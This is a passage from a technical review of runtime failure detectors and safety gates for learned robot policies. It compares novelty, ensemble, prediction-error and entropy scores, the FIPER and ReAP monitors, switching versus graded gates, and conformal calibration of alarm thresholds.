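The divergence may have little practical advantage over variance. In a simulated driving task, a safety monitor built on the divergence reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.93 for one built on variance. Including the command made a larger difference. Balanced accuracy was only 0.77 for a monitor that estimated how common the latent state was, but 0.92 for one that estimated how common the combination of state and command was. Seo and colleagues explain that a world model can predict a familiar-looking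 state from an unfamiliar situation, so a detector that examines only the predicted state may miss the novelty.

An ensemble also multiplies the computation. To limit this, Seo and colleagues left the large world model unchanged and trained five or ten small networks to imitate its predictions. An ordinary desktop computer then produced both the prediction and its uncertainty in under 0.1 seconds. They acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not faithfully capture the uncertainty of the world model it imitates.

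### Error between the predicted and the observed state

A world model also allows a direct measure of surprise. It predicts the next latent state, the robot carries out the command, the encoder processes the new observation, and the detector compares the two:

*s* = ‖*z*(observed) − *z*(predicted)‖² / *d*,

where *d* is the number of values in the latent state. Training requires recorded transitions, as it does for an ensemble, but a single model is enough. The score can reveal properties that no camera shows in advance, like the weight of the heavy box in Haider and colleagues' experiment.

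Plain distance treats every miss of the same size alike, although a miss of 2 centimetres means more in a steady process than in an erratic one. Some world models avoid this problem by working with probabilities. The one that Seo and colleagues use holds a belief about the latent state before the observation arrives and revises it afterwards. A quantity called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the belief has moved:

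*s* = KL(belief after the observation ‖ belief before it).

If both beliefs are bell curves of the same width, the score is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. A shift of 2 centimetres then scores 2 when the standard deviation is 1 centimetre, and 0.08 when it is 5 centimetres. The model already computes this score during training, as one part of the loss it learns to reduce. Seo and colleagues report that loss, averaged over a run, as a rough measure of how uncertain the model was.

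Prediction error is never zero on a real machine, and the useful part of it can be small. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the latent state that would follow a robot's action. When they gave it the wrong action, taken from another run of the same task, the distance between its prediction and the actual outcome rose from 9.68 to 10.35, or about 7%. A small rise was to be expected, because the policy in this test proposed one action at a time and a single action rarely changes a scene much. But most of the error was present even with the right action, so a gate triggered by unusual error would have to detect a small change on top of a large baseline.

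### Spread among the policy's own proposals

Many recent robot policies are generative. They turn random noise into a sequence of actions, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Running such a policy several times on the same observation gives several proposed sequences. If these differ greatly, the policy may not have learned what to do in that situation.

Variance is a poor measure of this spread because many tasks have more than one good solution. The robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, or grasp a cup from the side or from above. People demonstrate a task in different ways, and a policy that learns from them learns all of these options, which researchers call multimodal behaviour. The proposals then fall into widely separated groups, so the variance is high even though every proposal is sound.

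Entropy depends on how many different places the proposals occupy, not on how far apart those places are. To calculate it, Römer and colleagues divide the space around the robot's gripper into cells and count how many proposals put the gripper in each cell at a given future step. If *p* is the share of proposals in a cell, the entropy for that step is

*E* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

summed over all occupied cells. The score adds up the entropies of all *h* steps in the proposed sequence:

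*s* = *E*₁ + *E*₂ + … + *E*ₕ.

Suppose a robot draws 32 proposals for passing an obstacle. In one situation, 16 pass 20 centimetres to the left and 16 pass 20 centimetres to the right. The variance is 400 square centimetres, but if positions are divided into cells 2 centimetres wide, the proposals occupy only two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit. In another situation, the proposals are spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, which gives a variance of about 21 square centimetres and an entropy of 3 bits. Variance would therefore flag the first situation, where the robot has two clear plans, while entropy would flag the second, where it is undecided among eight nearby positions.

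The separation is incomplete because entropy still grows with the number of good options. In one of Römer and colleagues' tasks, a robot can stack three blocks in six ways. A policy that chose evenly among six precise plans could reach an entropy of 2.6 bits at a step, not far below the dithering robot's 3 bits. Adding up the entropy at each step also counts a single choice many times. The researchers accepted this because a histogram of whole sequences would need far more proposals than a robot can draw in time.

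This score needs no additional network, only a policy whose proposed actions can vary. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, normally returns the same action for the same input, so there is no variation to measure. To test FIPER on it, Liu and colleagues had to create variation artificially by sampling from the model in a way that is not normally used. Even with a suitable policy, the score measures only how much the proposed actions vary, so a policy that proposes the same bad action 32 times has an entropy of zero.

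### Before the command and after it

The four families differ in when the gate can have the score.

| Score | What it needs | What it can detect | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | Observations from successful runs | A situation that looks unfamiliar | Before the command |
| Ensemble disagreement | Recorded transitions and several networks | A combination of situation and command that the models have not learned | Before the command |
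| Prediction error | Recorded transitions, a world model and the next observation | An unexpected effect, including one with a hidden cause | After the command |
| Entropy of proposed actions | A policy whose proposals vary | Indecision about what to do | Before the command |

A machine can measure prediction error only after it acts, but it can still use that error to stop the next command. This is enough if trouble builds up over several steps, such as when a wheel begins to slip, but not if the first command does the damage.

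Of the four measures, only ensemble disagreement both depends on the proposed command and is available in time to stop it. A gate could use it to compare several commands in the same situation and choose the one whose predicted consequences differ least across the models. Random network distillation measures only the novelty of the situation, so it can't distinguish between those commands.

### FIPER: two scores that must agree

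A novelty score used alone also flags unfamiliar scenes that the policy can handle, and an entropy score used alone also flags brief uncertainty in the policy's actions, even when the policy then succeeds. Römer and colleagues therefore designed FIPER to raise an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain at the same time.

At each decision, FIPER computes a novelty score by random network distillation and an entropy score from a batch of 30 to 256 proposals. It sums each score over a sliding window of recent decisions so that one odd image does not trigger a prediction of failure. The researchers set a separate threshold for each sum from successful runs, and FIPER predicts failure if both sums exceed their thresholds.

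The researchers tested the method on five tasks. The three simulated tasks were sorting blocks into boxes with a robot arm, stacking blocks, and pushing a T-shaped object into place. In the two tasks on real robots, an arm folded a rope and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. They changed the sizes and positions of objects to provoke failures.

The FIPER paper compares FIPER with four other detectors. One measured the distance from the latent state to the nearest cluster of familiar states, and another estimated how probable the latent state was. A third applied random network distillation to the policy's actions. The fourth compared the overlapping parts of two successive action sequences to check whether the policy's plan stayed consistent.

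In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns to its right, and 50% is no better than guessing. Alarm time is the average time at which a detector flagged a run that did fail, as a share of the task's time limit.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs left alone | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest cluster | 61% | 99% | 24% | 9% |
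| Probability of latent state | 69% | 55% | 84% | 35% |
| Novelty of actions | 62% | 43% | 80% | 34% |
| Consistency of plan | 68% | 52% | 83% | 42% |
| FIPER's novelty score alone | 67% | 89% | 45% | 18% |
| FIPER's entropy score alone | 74% | 92% | 56% | 25% |
| FIPER | 78% | 92% | 65% | 30% |

FIPER had the best balanced accuracy, but it still raised a false alarm in about a third of the successful runs. It raises an alarm only when both scores are high. With the same type of threshold, a version that needed only one high score caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of the successful runs.

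The results behind the averages differ greatly between tasks. FIPER reached 66% on sorting, 73% on stacking and 71% on the T-shaped object, and at least one rival did as well or better on each. The entropy score alone reached 65%, 73% and 71%, so adding the novelty score made almost no difference in simulation. The combination helped on the rope, where accuracy rose from 82% to 85%, and the chair, where it rose from 80% to 96%. Those two tasks had only 20 test runs each, against 1,500 in simulation, yet each task counts equally in the average. Römer and colleagues also gave every detector the window length and threshold type that worked best across these same tasks, so all the results are probably a little optimistic.

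On average, FIPER raised the alarm 30% of the way through the time allowed, which is early but not necessarily before things went wrong. An alarm at 30% would count as an early success even if the robot had dropped the block at 20%.

### What a sliding window costs

A sliding window delays the alarm, as HTM's averaging of recent scores does. If a robot computes ten scores a second, a window of ten scores covers one second. If the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second, it travels 0.5 metres in that time, and braking at 1 metre per second squared adds another 12.5 centimetres.

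The full delay applies only if the score rises modestly. Suppose ordinary situations score 1 and the alarm sounds when the sum of the last ten scores exceeds 15. A situation that scores 7 pushes the sum to 16 at once, so the robot travels 5 centimetres before the alarm. A situation that scores 2 takes six steps and 30 centimetres, and one that scores 1.55 takes all ten steps. At a score of 1.5 the sum never exceeds 15, no matter how long the situation lasts.

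The delay grows if the policy carries out several actions between decisions, as all of Römer and colleagues' policies do. Suppose a robot executes ten actions a second but computes a new action sequence and score only after every eighth action. Ten scores then cover eight seconds, during which the robot travels 4 metres.

FIPER's best windows were even longer, at 25 and 50 decisions. The longest runs lasted 38 decisions with the T-shaped object and 22 with the chair, so at least one window on each task never filled, and its score was the sum of everything since the start of the run. Römer and colleagues criticise an earlier method for accumulating scores this way because it detects failures late. FIPER reduces this problem by comparing each sum with those from successful runs at the same point in the task.

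Computing the score also takes time. Liu and colleagues found that, on a data-centre graphics processor, a policy took 67 milliseconds to produce one action sequence, while FIPER, which has to sample many, took 225 milliseconds. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 11 centimetres in that time. The delay matters little if the robot is still carrying out the previous sequence, but a robot taking ten actions a second could not run a new check before each one.

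### ReAP: scoring the consequence of a command

ReAP, which Liu and colleagues presented in October 2026, predicts what the proposed command would do. It is trained in two stages, and in the first a detector learns to give each camera observation a risk between 0 and 1. The training data include failed runs as well as successful ones, so ReAP measures resemblance to known failures rather than novelty. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed run, so nobody has to mark when the failure began.

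In the second stage, the detector stays fixed and another network learns to predict how the latent state will change if the robot carries out the proposed actions. ReAP passes the predicted state through the same detector to obtain a future risk:

*s* = risk(*z* + predicted change from *z* and the proposed actions).

The detector raises an alarm if either the present or the future risk is too high. For most policies it looks ten actions ahead. At ten actions a second, that is one second, the same time that a ten-score window spans. Looking 20 or 30 actions ahead gave slightly worse results.

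Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on four robot policies in simulation. Their main measure resembles balanced accuracy but gives more credit for earlier alarms. Detecting a failure halfway through the run gets half credit, and detecting it at the end gets none. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. ReAP scored between 0.65 and 0.78, beating the best rival on each policy by 3% to 13%. On plain balanced accuracy, another monitor, FIPER, scored higher than ReAP on two of the four policies (0.81 against 0.77 and 0.82 against 0.79), so much of ReAP's lead came from warning earlier.

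The look-ahead contributed less than one might expect. The present-risk detector alone scored between 0.63 and 0.75, and the future-risk predictor alone scored about the same, between 0.64 and 0.76. The predictor did use the proposed actions, because its score for one policy fell from 0.68 to 0.62 when it received actions from a different run. But the present observation apparently contained most of the information useful to the monitor.

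The researchers also tested ReAP on a real two-armed robot, with 40 runs per task. Its balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. The predictor added about 14 milliseconds to each decision. The researchers recorded the alarms but did not let them affect the robot, so the runs did not test whether acting on an alarm would have prevented a failure.

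They also tested whether the alarms come before the failure, which FIPER's alarm times don't show. A vision-language model examined frames from each failed run and estimated when the failure began. For OpenVLA, ReAP's alarms came before that point by 8% of the run's length on average, and FIPER's came after it by 49%. FIPER had to rely on artificial variety in OpenVLA's proposals, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison. For the second policy, π₀, which produces varied proposals by design, ReAP's alarms were 5% early and FIPER's were 18% late. These averages cover only the failures that each monitor detected, and the starting points are a model's estimates rather than human judgements. Still, they suggest that FIPER often detects a failure already in progress instead of predicting it.

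ReAP's training data includes failures, whereas FIPER learns from successes alone. To test how far this advantage extends, Liu and colleagues trained the monitors on seven tasks and applied them to three others, after adjusting the thresholds to the new tasks. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.68, against 0.66 for random network distillation, a simple novelty score, and 0.60 for FIPER. ReAP's results varied by about 0.07 between repetitions, so its lead of 0.02 means it was hardly better than the novelty score on unfamiliar tasks.

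## Should the gate block the command or weaken it?

An all-or-nothing gate switches between the policy and the fallback, so an engineer checking it has to study two controllers and one rule for choosing between them. Seo and colleagues use this kind of gate in the safety filter they build on their ensemble. The filter passes the policy's command if the world model predicts that the robot could still avoid failure afterwards. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over completely.

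The fallback can also be a pause. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026), a fast reinforcement learning policy stops and waits for a plan from a small language model whenever its epistemic uncertainty exceeds 0.1. Its average uncertainty on validation data was about 0.09, so ordinary situations lie close to the threshold, and a switch works worst when the score stays there.

### Chattering and its cures

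Suppose the threshold is 3 and the scores on successive steps are 2.9, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.1. The differences may be only sensor noise, but the robot is told to drive, stop, drive and stop. Engineers call this chattering, and it can also happen without noise. If a robot's prediction errors grow with its speed, the gate stops the robot when the errors get too large. The errors then shrink, the gate opens, and the robot speeds up until the gate stops it again.

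Chattering, or rapid switching between two controllers, can make a machine unstable as well as wear out its motors. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* that the instability can occur even if each controller is stable on its own. A stable controller may let a disturbance grow briefly before shrinking it. If the gate always switches while the disturbance is growing, the disturbance never shrinks.

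One cure is hysteresis, which means separate thresholds for closing and opening the gate. If the gate closes above 3 and reopens only below 2, the four scores above close it once and it stays closed. Another is a minimum hold time, or dwell time, during which the gate may not switch again. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a condition for how long the hold must be to keep the machine's state within bounds:

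*τ* > log *κ* / log(1/*ρ*).

Here *τ* is the number of steps, *κ* is the limit on how much a disturbance can grow under one controller, and *ρ* is the factor by which it then shrinks at each step. If a disturbance can grow fourfold and then shrinks by 10% a step, the hold must last at least 14 steps.

Hysteresis can produce a hold time by itself, because a score that changes gradually takes time to cross the gap between the two thresholds. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves this for a score that depends smoothly on the system's state. A novelty score computed from camera images may not meet that condition, since it can jump from 1 to 6 in one frame when someone switches on a lamp.

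A designer can also keep the switching unchanged and smooth the resulting command with a low-pass filter, which limits how fast the command can change. *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that stronger smoothing also slows the response. If the filter's time constant is half a second, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel another 25 centimetres after the gate commands a stop.

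### What the cures cost

Hysteresis with a lower reopening threshold and a minimum hold time both keep the fallback in charge longer than the original threshold would. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) analyses a rule that lets a learned controller resume only after the risk has been acceptable for *T* seconds. The rule prevents chattering and gives the learned controller a better starting state, but that controller then runs in fewer situations. *Robust output stabilization* (2009) notes that long hold times also make a system settle more slowly.

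Jäger and colleagues measured the drawback on a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. A learned controller drove until the robot's position or heading relative to the path left a set of safe states, and then a simple path-following controller took over. To choose the hold time, they simulated the simple controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each and took the longest time it needed to settle on the path, which was 12.45 seconds.

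| Controller on the square track | Average speed | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Learned controller with switch | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |
| Simple controller alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |

The switch kept the robot within its limit but slowed it to almost exactly the speed it would have had under the simple controller alone. The hold time probably explains much of this. At the simple controller's top speed of 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers about 6 metres during the 12.45-second hold, and the straight sections between corners were only 7.5 or 10 metres long. Jäger and colleagues also blame their cautious estimate of the safe states. On a gently curving track, the switch reduced the speed only from 0.544 to 0.543 metres per second. Novelty did not trigger the switch in this experiment, but a hold time takes control away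 from the policy whatever the trigger.

Whether the hold applies in both directions also matters for safety. Jäger and colleagues' robot must wait before it returns to the learned controller but can leave it at any moment. The filter in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* keeps every controller active for the minimum time. If it were used as a safety gate and a new alarm came just after the policy had resumed, the machine would have to keep executing the policy's commands for several steps.

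### A halt driven directly by surprise

In *The Sensation Modulating Network*, Nagarjuna and Karnam (2026) propose a model of the body in which surprise directly halts movement. They argue that a body needs "haltability", the ability to hold a posture actively still, to become able to direct its attention at objects. Each joint in the model has two opposing muscles, and surprise is the difference between a sensor's reading and the reading a predictor expected in the current posture.

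The body halts when surprise exceeds a threshold and, because the gate has hysteresis, moves again only when surprise falls below half that threshold. If the threshold is 2, a surprise of 2.1 halts the body, which stays halted at 1.5 and moves again at 0.9.

During a halt, both muscles at the joint keep their force and pull against each other, which holds the posture and keeps the joint ready to move. In Nagarjuna and Karnam's simulations, a joint resumed its movement 121 to 172 milliseconds after a halt, compared with 311 milliseconds in a model based on classical inhibition. They did not test whether halting prevents harm.

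An engineer who copied the rule would face two problems. In the equations, both muscles return to the same baseline activation, so a heavy load would probably pull the joint down until the muscles' stiffness balanced the weight. The predictor also keeps learning during the halt, so surprise can fade, as HTM's anomaly score does, and the body can move again while the danger remains.

### The sigmoid gate in S3Q

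A graded gate avoids an abrupt stop by weakening the command as the score rises. *From S3Q Theory to Implementation* (Grinberg, Schleisman and colleagues, September 2026) includes one in its proposed architecture for machine consciousness but reports no experiments. S3Q theory ties consciousness to simulated, situated and structurally coherent representations.

Its score measures surprise. A world model divides the scene into objects and predicts each object's next state, along with a standard deviation that expresses how accurate it expects the prediction to be. The system divides each object's prediction error by that standard deviation, and the largest result is the score *e*. The gate is then

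*g* = sigmoid(*k*(*e* − *h*)),

and the actuators receive *m* = (1 − *g*) · *u*. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The constant *h* is the score at which the gate is half closed, and *k* determines how steeply it closes. A second signal can also raise *g*, for example to keep the body still while the system imagines or sleeps.

With *k* = 4 and *h* = 3, the gate behaves as follows.

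| Score *e* | Gate *g* | Share of the command executed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 2.9 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3.1 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 2% |

The noise that made the switch turn the command fully on and off now moves the command between 60% and 40% of full strength, so the robot still shakes, but less. With *k* = 40, the gate would be at 0.02 for a score of 2.9 and at 0.98 for a score of 3.1, so it would act almost like a switch again.

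A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so this gate also lets some of the command through. If the policy commands 1 metre per second and the score stays at 4, the robot still moves forward about a metre a minute. To stop it completely, the designer has to add a cut-off.

Dividing the error by the standard deviation keeps the gate open when the world is merely noisy, but the gate then depends on the model's estimate of that noise. Grinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such models may overestimate their variance. For example, an error of 6 with a standard deviation of 2 gives a score of 3, which half-closes the gate. If the model overestimates the standard deviation as 4, the score falls to 1.5 and the gate lets almost the whole command through.

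### Halving a torque and halving a speed

Whether weakening a command makes it safer depends on what the command controls. Suppose a robot arm needs a torque of 6 newton metres at its shoulder to hold a load, and the policy commands 10 newton metres to lift it. At *g* = 0.5 the motor delivers only 5 newton metres, and the load drops. With the settings above, the arm can no longer hold the load once the score passes about 2.9. The unexpected fall may then raise the score, which reduces the torque further.

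The grading is only part of the problem, since a switch that cuts the torque to zero would drop the load even faster. The S3Q formula also has no fallback command, which is the same as a fallback of zero. The general formula, which mixes in a fallback command *b*, solves the problem if *b* is the 6 newton metres that hold the load. The arm then receives 8 newton metres at *g* = 0.5 and lifts more gently, and it receives 6 at *g* = 1 and holds still.

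If the policy commands a speed instead, the simple formula works much better, because a lower-level controller supplies whatever torque is needed to move the load at that speed. At *g* = 0.5 the arm lifts at half speed, and at *g* = 1 it stops and holds the load in the air.

| Command | Policy proposes | Executed at *g* = 0.5 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque of a joint that needs 6 N m to hold its load | 10 N m | 5 N m | The load drops |
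| Upward speed of the hand | 0.4 m/s | 0.2 m/s | The load rises slowly |
| Distance of the hand from the robot's base | 0.8 m | 0.4 m | The hand pulls back towards the base |
| Braking force of a car | Full | Half | The car takes about twice as far to stop |

Weakening a command is safe only if zero and every value between the command and zero are safe. Speed commands for an arm on a fixed base usually meet this condition, but torques, absolute positions and braking forces usually don't. A policy that outputs several kinds of command, such as a hand's speed and grip force, needs a separate rule for each.

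Even a change of speed can have side effects, because the policy learned from movements at a certain pace. *FreeSpeed* (2026) compared ways of running robot policies at double speed and found that some moved the policy's inputs further from the training data. The experiment does not show that slowing down has the same effect, but if it does, a gate that slowed the robot could raise the novelty score it responds to.

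### Reflexes and curiosity

S3Q has two exceptions to the rule that surprise weakens movement. The first is that a reflex forces *g* to 0, which opens the gate. This makes sense for a hand that touches a hot surface, because the pain is surprising and the gate would otherwise weaken the withdrawal. But an open gate also lets through whatever the policy has proposed, so a safe implementation would also have to replace the policy's command with the reflex.

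The second exception depends on value, which is a learned component's prediction of how much reward the current situation will bring, with negative numbers for bad outcomes. When surprise is moderate, the machine hesitates and *g* rises, whatever the predicted value. When surprise is large, the machine withdraws if the predicted value is clearly negative; if the value is neutral or positive, *g* falls and the machine explores whatever surprised it.

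Protection against very surprising situations therefore depends on the value estimate. A household robot that has never seen burning oil might predict a value near zero for it, because nothing in its experience connects the sight with a bad outcome. In S3Q, that neutral value leads to exploration, so the gate opens and the robot moves closer. Both the surprise and the value estimate come from learned models, and the value estimate has little training behind it when the input is very surprising.

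Grinberg and colleagues present this behaviour as a testable prediction about minds, and an animal that froze at everything new would learn little. But a safety gate would be more cautious with the reverse default, letting the machine explore only if it had positive evidence that exploring was safe.

The published equations do not produce the behaviour. The final *g* is the larger of the surprise signal and the context signal, so a low context signal cannot open a gate that surprise has closed. At a score of 6, with the settings above, *g* stays above 0.9999 whatever the predicted value. This near-total suppression would also block withdrawal from a dangerous object. An implementer would need an additional rule to open the gate in both cases, and Grinberg and colleagues do not specify one.

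The choice between hesitating, exploring and withdrawing also depends only on the current surprise and predicted value, with no memory of earlier choices. If the predicted value hovers near its threshold, the robot could alternate between stepping towards an object and stepping away from it. The smooth gate does not prevent this chattering, because the choice of behaviour still changes abruptly.

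### Slowing, replanning and blending

Several designs lie between a stop and a uniformly weakened command. The simplest slows the robot down. Halving the speed doubles the time the robot has to observe before it reaches an obstacle and cuts its braking distance to a quarter.

Another design shortens the sequence of actions that the robot executes before it takes a new observation. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) applies this to generative policies. Shortly before the policy finishes turning noise into a sequence, the method estimates each action's uncertainty, meaning how much the action could still change. The robot executes the sequence up to the point where the average uncertainty rises most sharply, then observes and plans again. Each command runs at full strength, so the arm does not drop its load.

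In a simulated test that shifted objects from their usual positions, this raised the success rate to 49.2%, from 47.2% when always executing ten actions, but computing each sequence took 204 milliseconds instead of 68. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) found that success rises and then falls as a robot executes more of each sequence, so replanning after every action is not the best setting. Ben-Ami and colleagues explain that frequent replanning can make movements discontinuous.

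The method is also weak as a safety gate because it responds to changes in uncertainty within a sequence rather than to the overall level. Suppose five planned actions have uncertainties of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5. The running average rises most sharply after the third action, so the robot executes the first three. If all five uncertainties were ten times higher, it would still execute the first three.

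Blending with a fallback controller does respond to the level. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, combined an ensemble of learned policies with a hand-built controller. The blended command is centred on

*m* = *w* · *u* + (1 − *w*) · *b*, with *w* = *σ*ᵇ² / (*σ*ᵘ² + *σ*ᵇ²),

where *σ*ᵘ is the uncertainty of the policies and *σ*ᵇ that of the hand-built controller. Suppose the policies propose a speed of 0.8 and the controller proposes 0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.2. If the policies' uncertainty is 0.1, they get a weight of 0.8 and the result is 0.68. If it rises to 0.4, their weight falls to 0.2 and the result is 0.32.

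On two routes through a cluttered office, a robot with this blend reached its goal in 135 and 117 seconds. The hand-built controller alone took 274 and 277 seconds, and a learned policy alone failed on both routes. Rana and colleagues preferred blending because abrupt switching can make a robot jittery, but they did not test switching for comparison. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), a longer account of the method, assumes that the hand-built controller is reasonably competent and avoids risk. The designer also sets a minimum for that controller's uncertainty by hand, which partly determines how soon it takes over. Like any mixture, the blend can average two safe commands into an unsafe one.

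The fallback in *A context-adaptive policy framework for robust and reactive robotic manipulation* (2024) steers the robot back towards familiar states by following the direction in which epistemic uncertainty falls fastest. Its influence grows smoothly with distance from the training data. This can help if the arm has strayed into an unusual position, but it is less useful if an unfamiliar object has appeared on the table, because moving the arm does not make the object familiar.

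A hard switch can also use a graded measure of uncertainty. Seo and colleagues give every predicted state a safety margin, which is the smaller of its distance from a known type of failure and the amount by which its uncertainty falls below a threshold. They train a value function to estimate the lowest margin the robot would later reach if it did its best to stay safe. When this value gets close to zero, the fallback takes over completely, so the robot can turn away before it enters a state where the model is highly uncertain. Other filters guard against a wider range of outcomes as uncertainty grows.

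### Why weights that sum to one cannot reveal that every model is wrong

Some controllers spread control over several learned models instead of using a single policy and a fallback. MOSAIC, a theory of human movement that Daniel Wolpert, Mitsuo Kawato and colleagues developed around 2000, is a well-known example. It pairs several controllers with models that predict the results of movement, for instance one pair for a full cup and another for an empty one. Each pair receives a weight, called its responsibility, that depends on how well its model has just predicted. In a simple version,

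*w*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ / (*L*₁ + … + *L*ₙ), with *L*ᵢ = exp(−*e*ᵢ²/2),

where *e*ᵢ is the prediction error of model *i* in standard deviations. The executed command is the weighted average of all the controllers' commands.

The division makes the weights sum to one, however large the errors are. Suppose three models have errors of 1, 3 and 3 standard deviations. The first gets a weight of 0.96, which is reasonable because it predicts well. If the robot then picks up something that none of the models fits, and the errors become 10, 10.5 and 10.5, the first model's weight rises to 0.99. The weights depend only on how the models compare with each other, so the command goes out at full strength even when all of them predict badly.

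The missing information is in the sum before the division. The sum is about 0.63 in the first case and about 2 × 10⁻²² in the second, so a gate could close whenever it is very small. The designer could instead add a "none of these models" option with a fallback and a constant *L* of, say, 0.01. Its weight would be less than 2% in the first case and almost 100% in the second.

Rana and colleagues' blend has the same limitation because its two weights also sum to one. If both controllers are very uncertain, the robot still executes a command midway between theirs. The blend's calculated uncertainty is even lower than either controller's. For example, two controllers with uncertainties of 1 give a blend with an uncertainty of 0.71.

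### A switch and a smooth filter on the same robot

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest direct comparison of the two forms. A robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them, using a policy learned from both careful and careless demonstrations. The researchers trained a value function to judge, from camera images and a proposed action, how safely the robot could continue, and used it in two ways.

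The switch replaced the policy's action with a fallback policy's action whenever the value was too low. The smooth filter generated thousands of alternative actions, kept those that preserved most of the safety available at that moment, and executed the one closest to the policy's proposal. If none qualified, it also used the fallback. The filter therefore changed an unsafe action only as much as necessary, instead of weakening it uniformly. Each method had 60 runs, 20 from each of three starting positions.

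| Method | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth filter | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Smooth filter with an abrupt value function | 0% | 62% | 38% |

The switch and the smooth filter both prevented every spill, but the switch made the arm stall instead, while the smooth filter often guided it to a better grip. The experiment shows a large difference in how much work the robot gets done, but it does not prove that the two methods are equally safe, because with no spills in 60 runs, the true spill rate for either could still be as high as about 5%.

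The last row shows that a smooth filter also needs a smooth score. Nakamura and colleagues trained one version of the value function on a classifier whose output jumps from "safe" to "failed", and the resulting filter did no better than the switch. The resulting score is nearly the same for safe and risky actions until just before the failure, so the filter has no basis for a small, early correction. A novelty score that jumps from low to high would cause the same problem for the sigmoid gate.

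The smooth filter still stalled in 12 of the 20 runs from one starting position. Nakamura and colleagues explain that its corrections sometimes pushed the arm into situations unlike the policy's training data, where the policy could not finish the task.

In this experiment, predicted failure triggered the filter. The result may not hold when novelty is the trigger, and there seems to be no comparable test of a switch and a graded gate for that case. Nakamura and colleagues' value function rates each possible action, so the filter can find a safer one nearby. A novelty score, such as one from random network distillation, rates only the situation, so a graded gate that uses it can weaken the policy's command but cannot identify a better one.

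## How is the alarm threshold set, and what goes wrong when it is set badly?

A switch needs a threshold and a graded gate needs a midpoint, and the designer has to choose that number before knowing which hazards the robot will meet. Examples of failure are usually scarce because collecting them can mean crashing the robot hundreds of times. Successful runs are easier to record, so many researchers set the threshold from those alone, usually by conformal calibration.

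### Conformal calibration step by step

The designer first trains the policy and the detector, then records *N* further successful runs that play no part in the training. The detector scores every step, and the designer notes each run's highest score. The designer then chooses a target false-alarm rate *α* (alpha), sorts the *N* peaks from lowest to highest, and takes as the threshold the peak at position

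*k* = (*N* + 1) · (1 − *α*), rounded up.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) set the threshold this way for a surgical robot in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, using 19 runs per task and a target of 5%. The position was 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold was the highest of the 19 peaks.

To see why the rule works, suppose the robot completes one more successful run under the same conditions. Nothing about the conditions sets this run apart from the other 19, so its peak is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest among the 20. It causes a false alarm only if it is the highest, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 20. Statisticians call such runs exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The argument holds for a distribution of any shape and for any score, even a poor one.

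The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the designer might have recorded. If the recorded runs have unusually low peaks, the threshold will be too low and cause too many false alarms. With 19 runs and the highest peak as the threshold, the actual false-alarm rate is above 10% in about one case in seven (0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14). This may have happened when Huang and colleagues calibrated a simpler prediction-error score in the same way, since it raised false alarms in 4 of 20 successful runs of one task.

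### Whole runs instead of single steps

Neighbouring steps in a run resemble each other and, as Seo and colleagues point out, each step depends on everything that came before it. The steps are therefore not exchangeable, so even if each of the 19 runs had 500 steps, the designer could not treat them as 9,500 exchangeable calibration points. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) deals with this by smoothing the scores and keeping only each run's maximum. It also repeats the calibration on 32 random halves of the data and averages the thresholds, so that the result depends less on any one selection.

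An operator also could not tell from a per-step rate how many runs would have a false alarm. Suppose a detector runs 50 times a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of steps, or about 180 of the 180,000 steps in an hour. If these alarms occurred independently, about 95% of one-minute runs would contain at least one. If they came in six bursts of 30, only about 10% would. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the problem because it limits the chance that a successful run contains any alarm.

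The guarantee then depends on the length of a run. A 5% rate for one-minute runs still allows an average of three runs with false alarms per hour. The rate does not apply to a ten-minute run, because the score has ten times as long to reach an unusual peak.

Seo and colleagues use a more tolerant version, taking a high percentile of each run's scores instead of the maximum so that one noisy value doesn't determine the result. If they took the 90th percentile, a successful one-minute run at 50 steps a second could contain 300 steps above the threshold and still satisfy the guarantee. This may suit labeling regions of a world model as unreliable, but it would not suit a gate that stops the robot at the first alarm.

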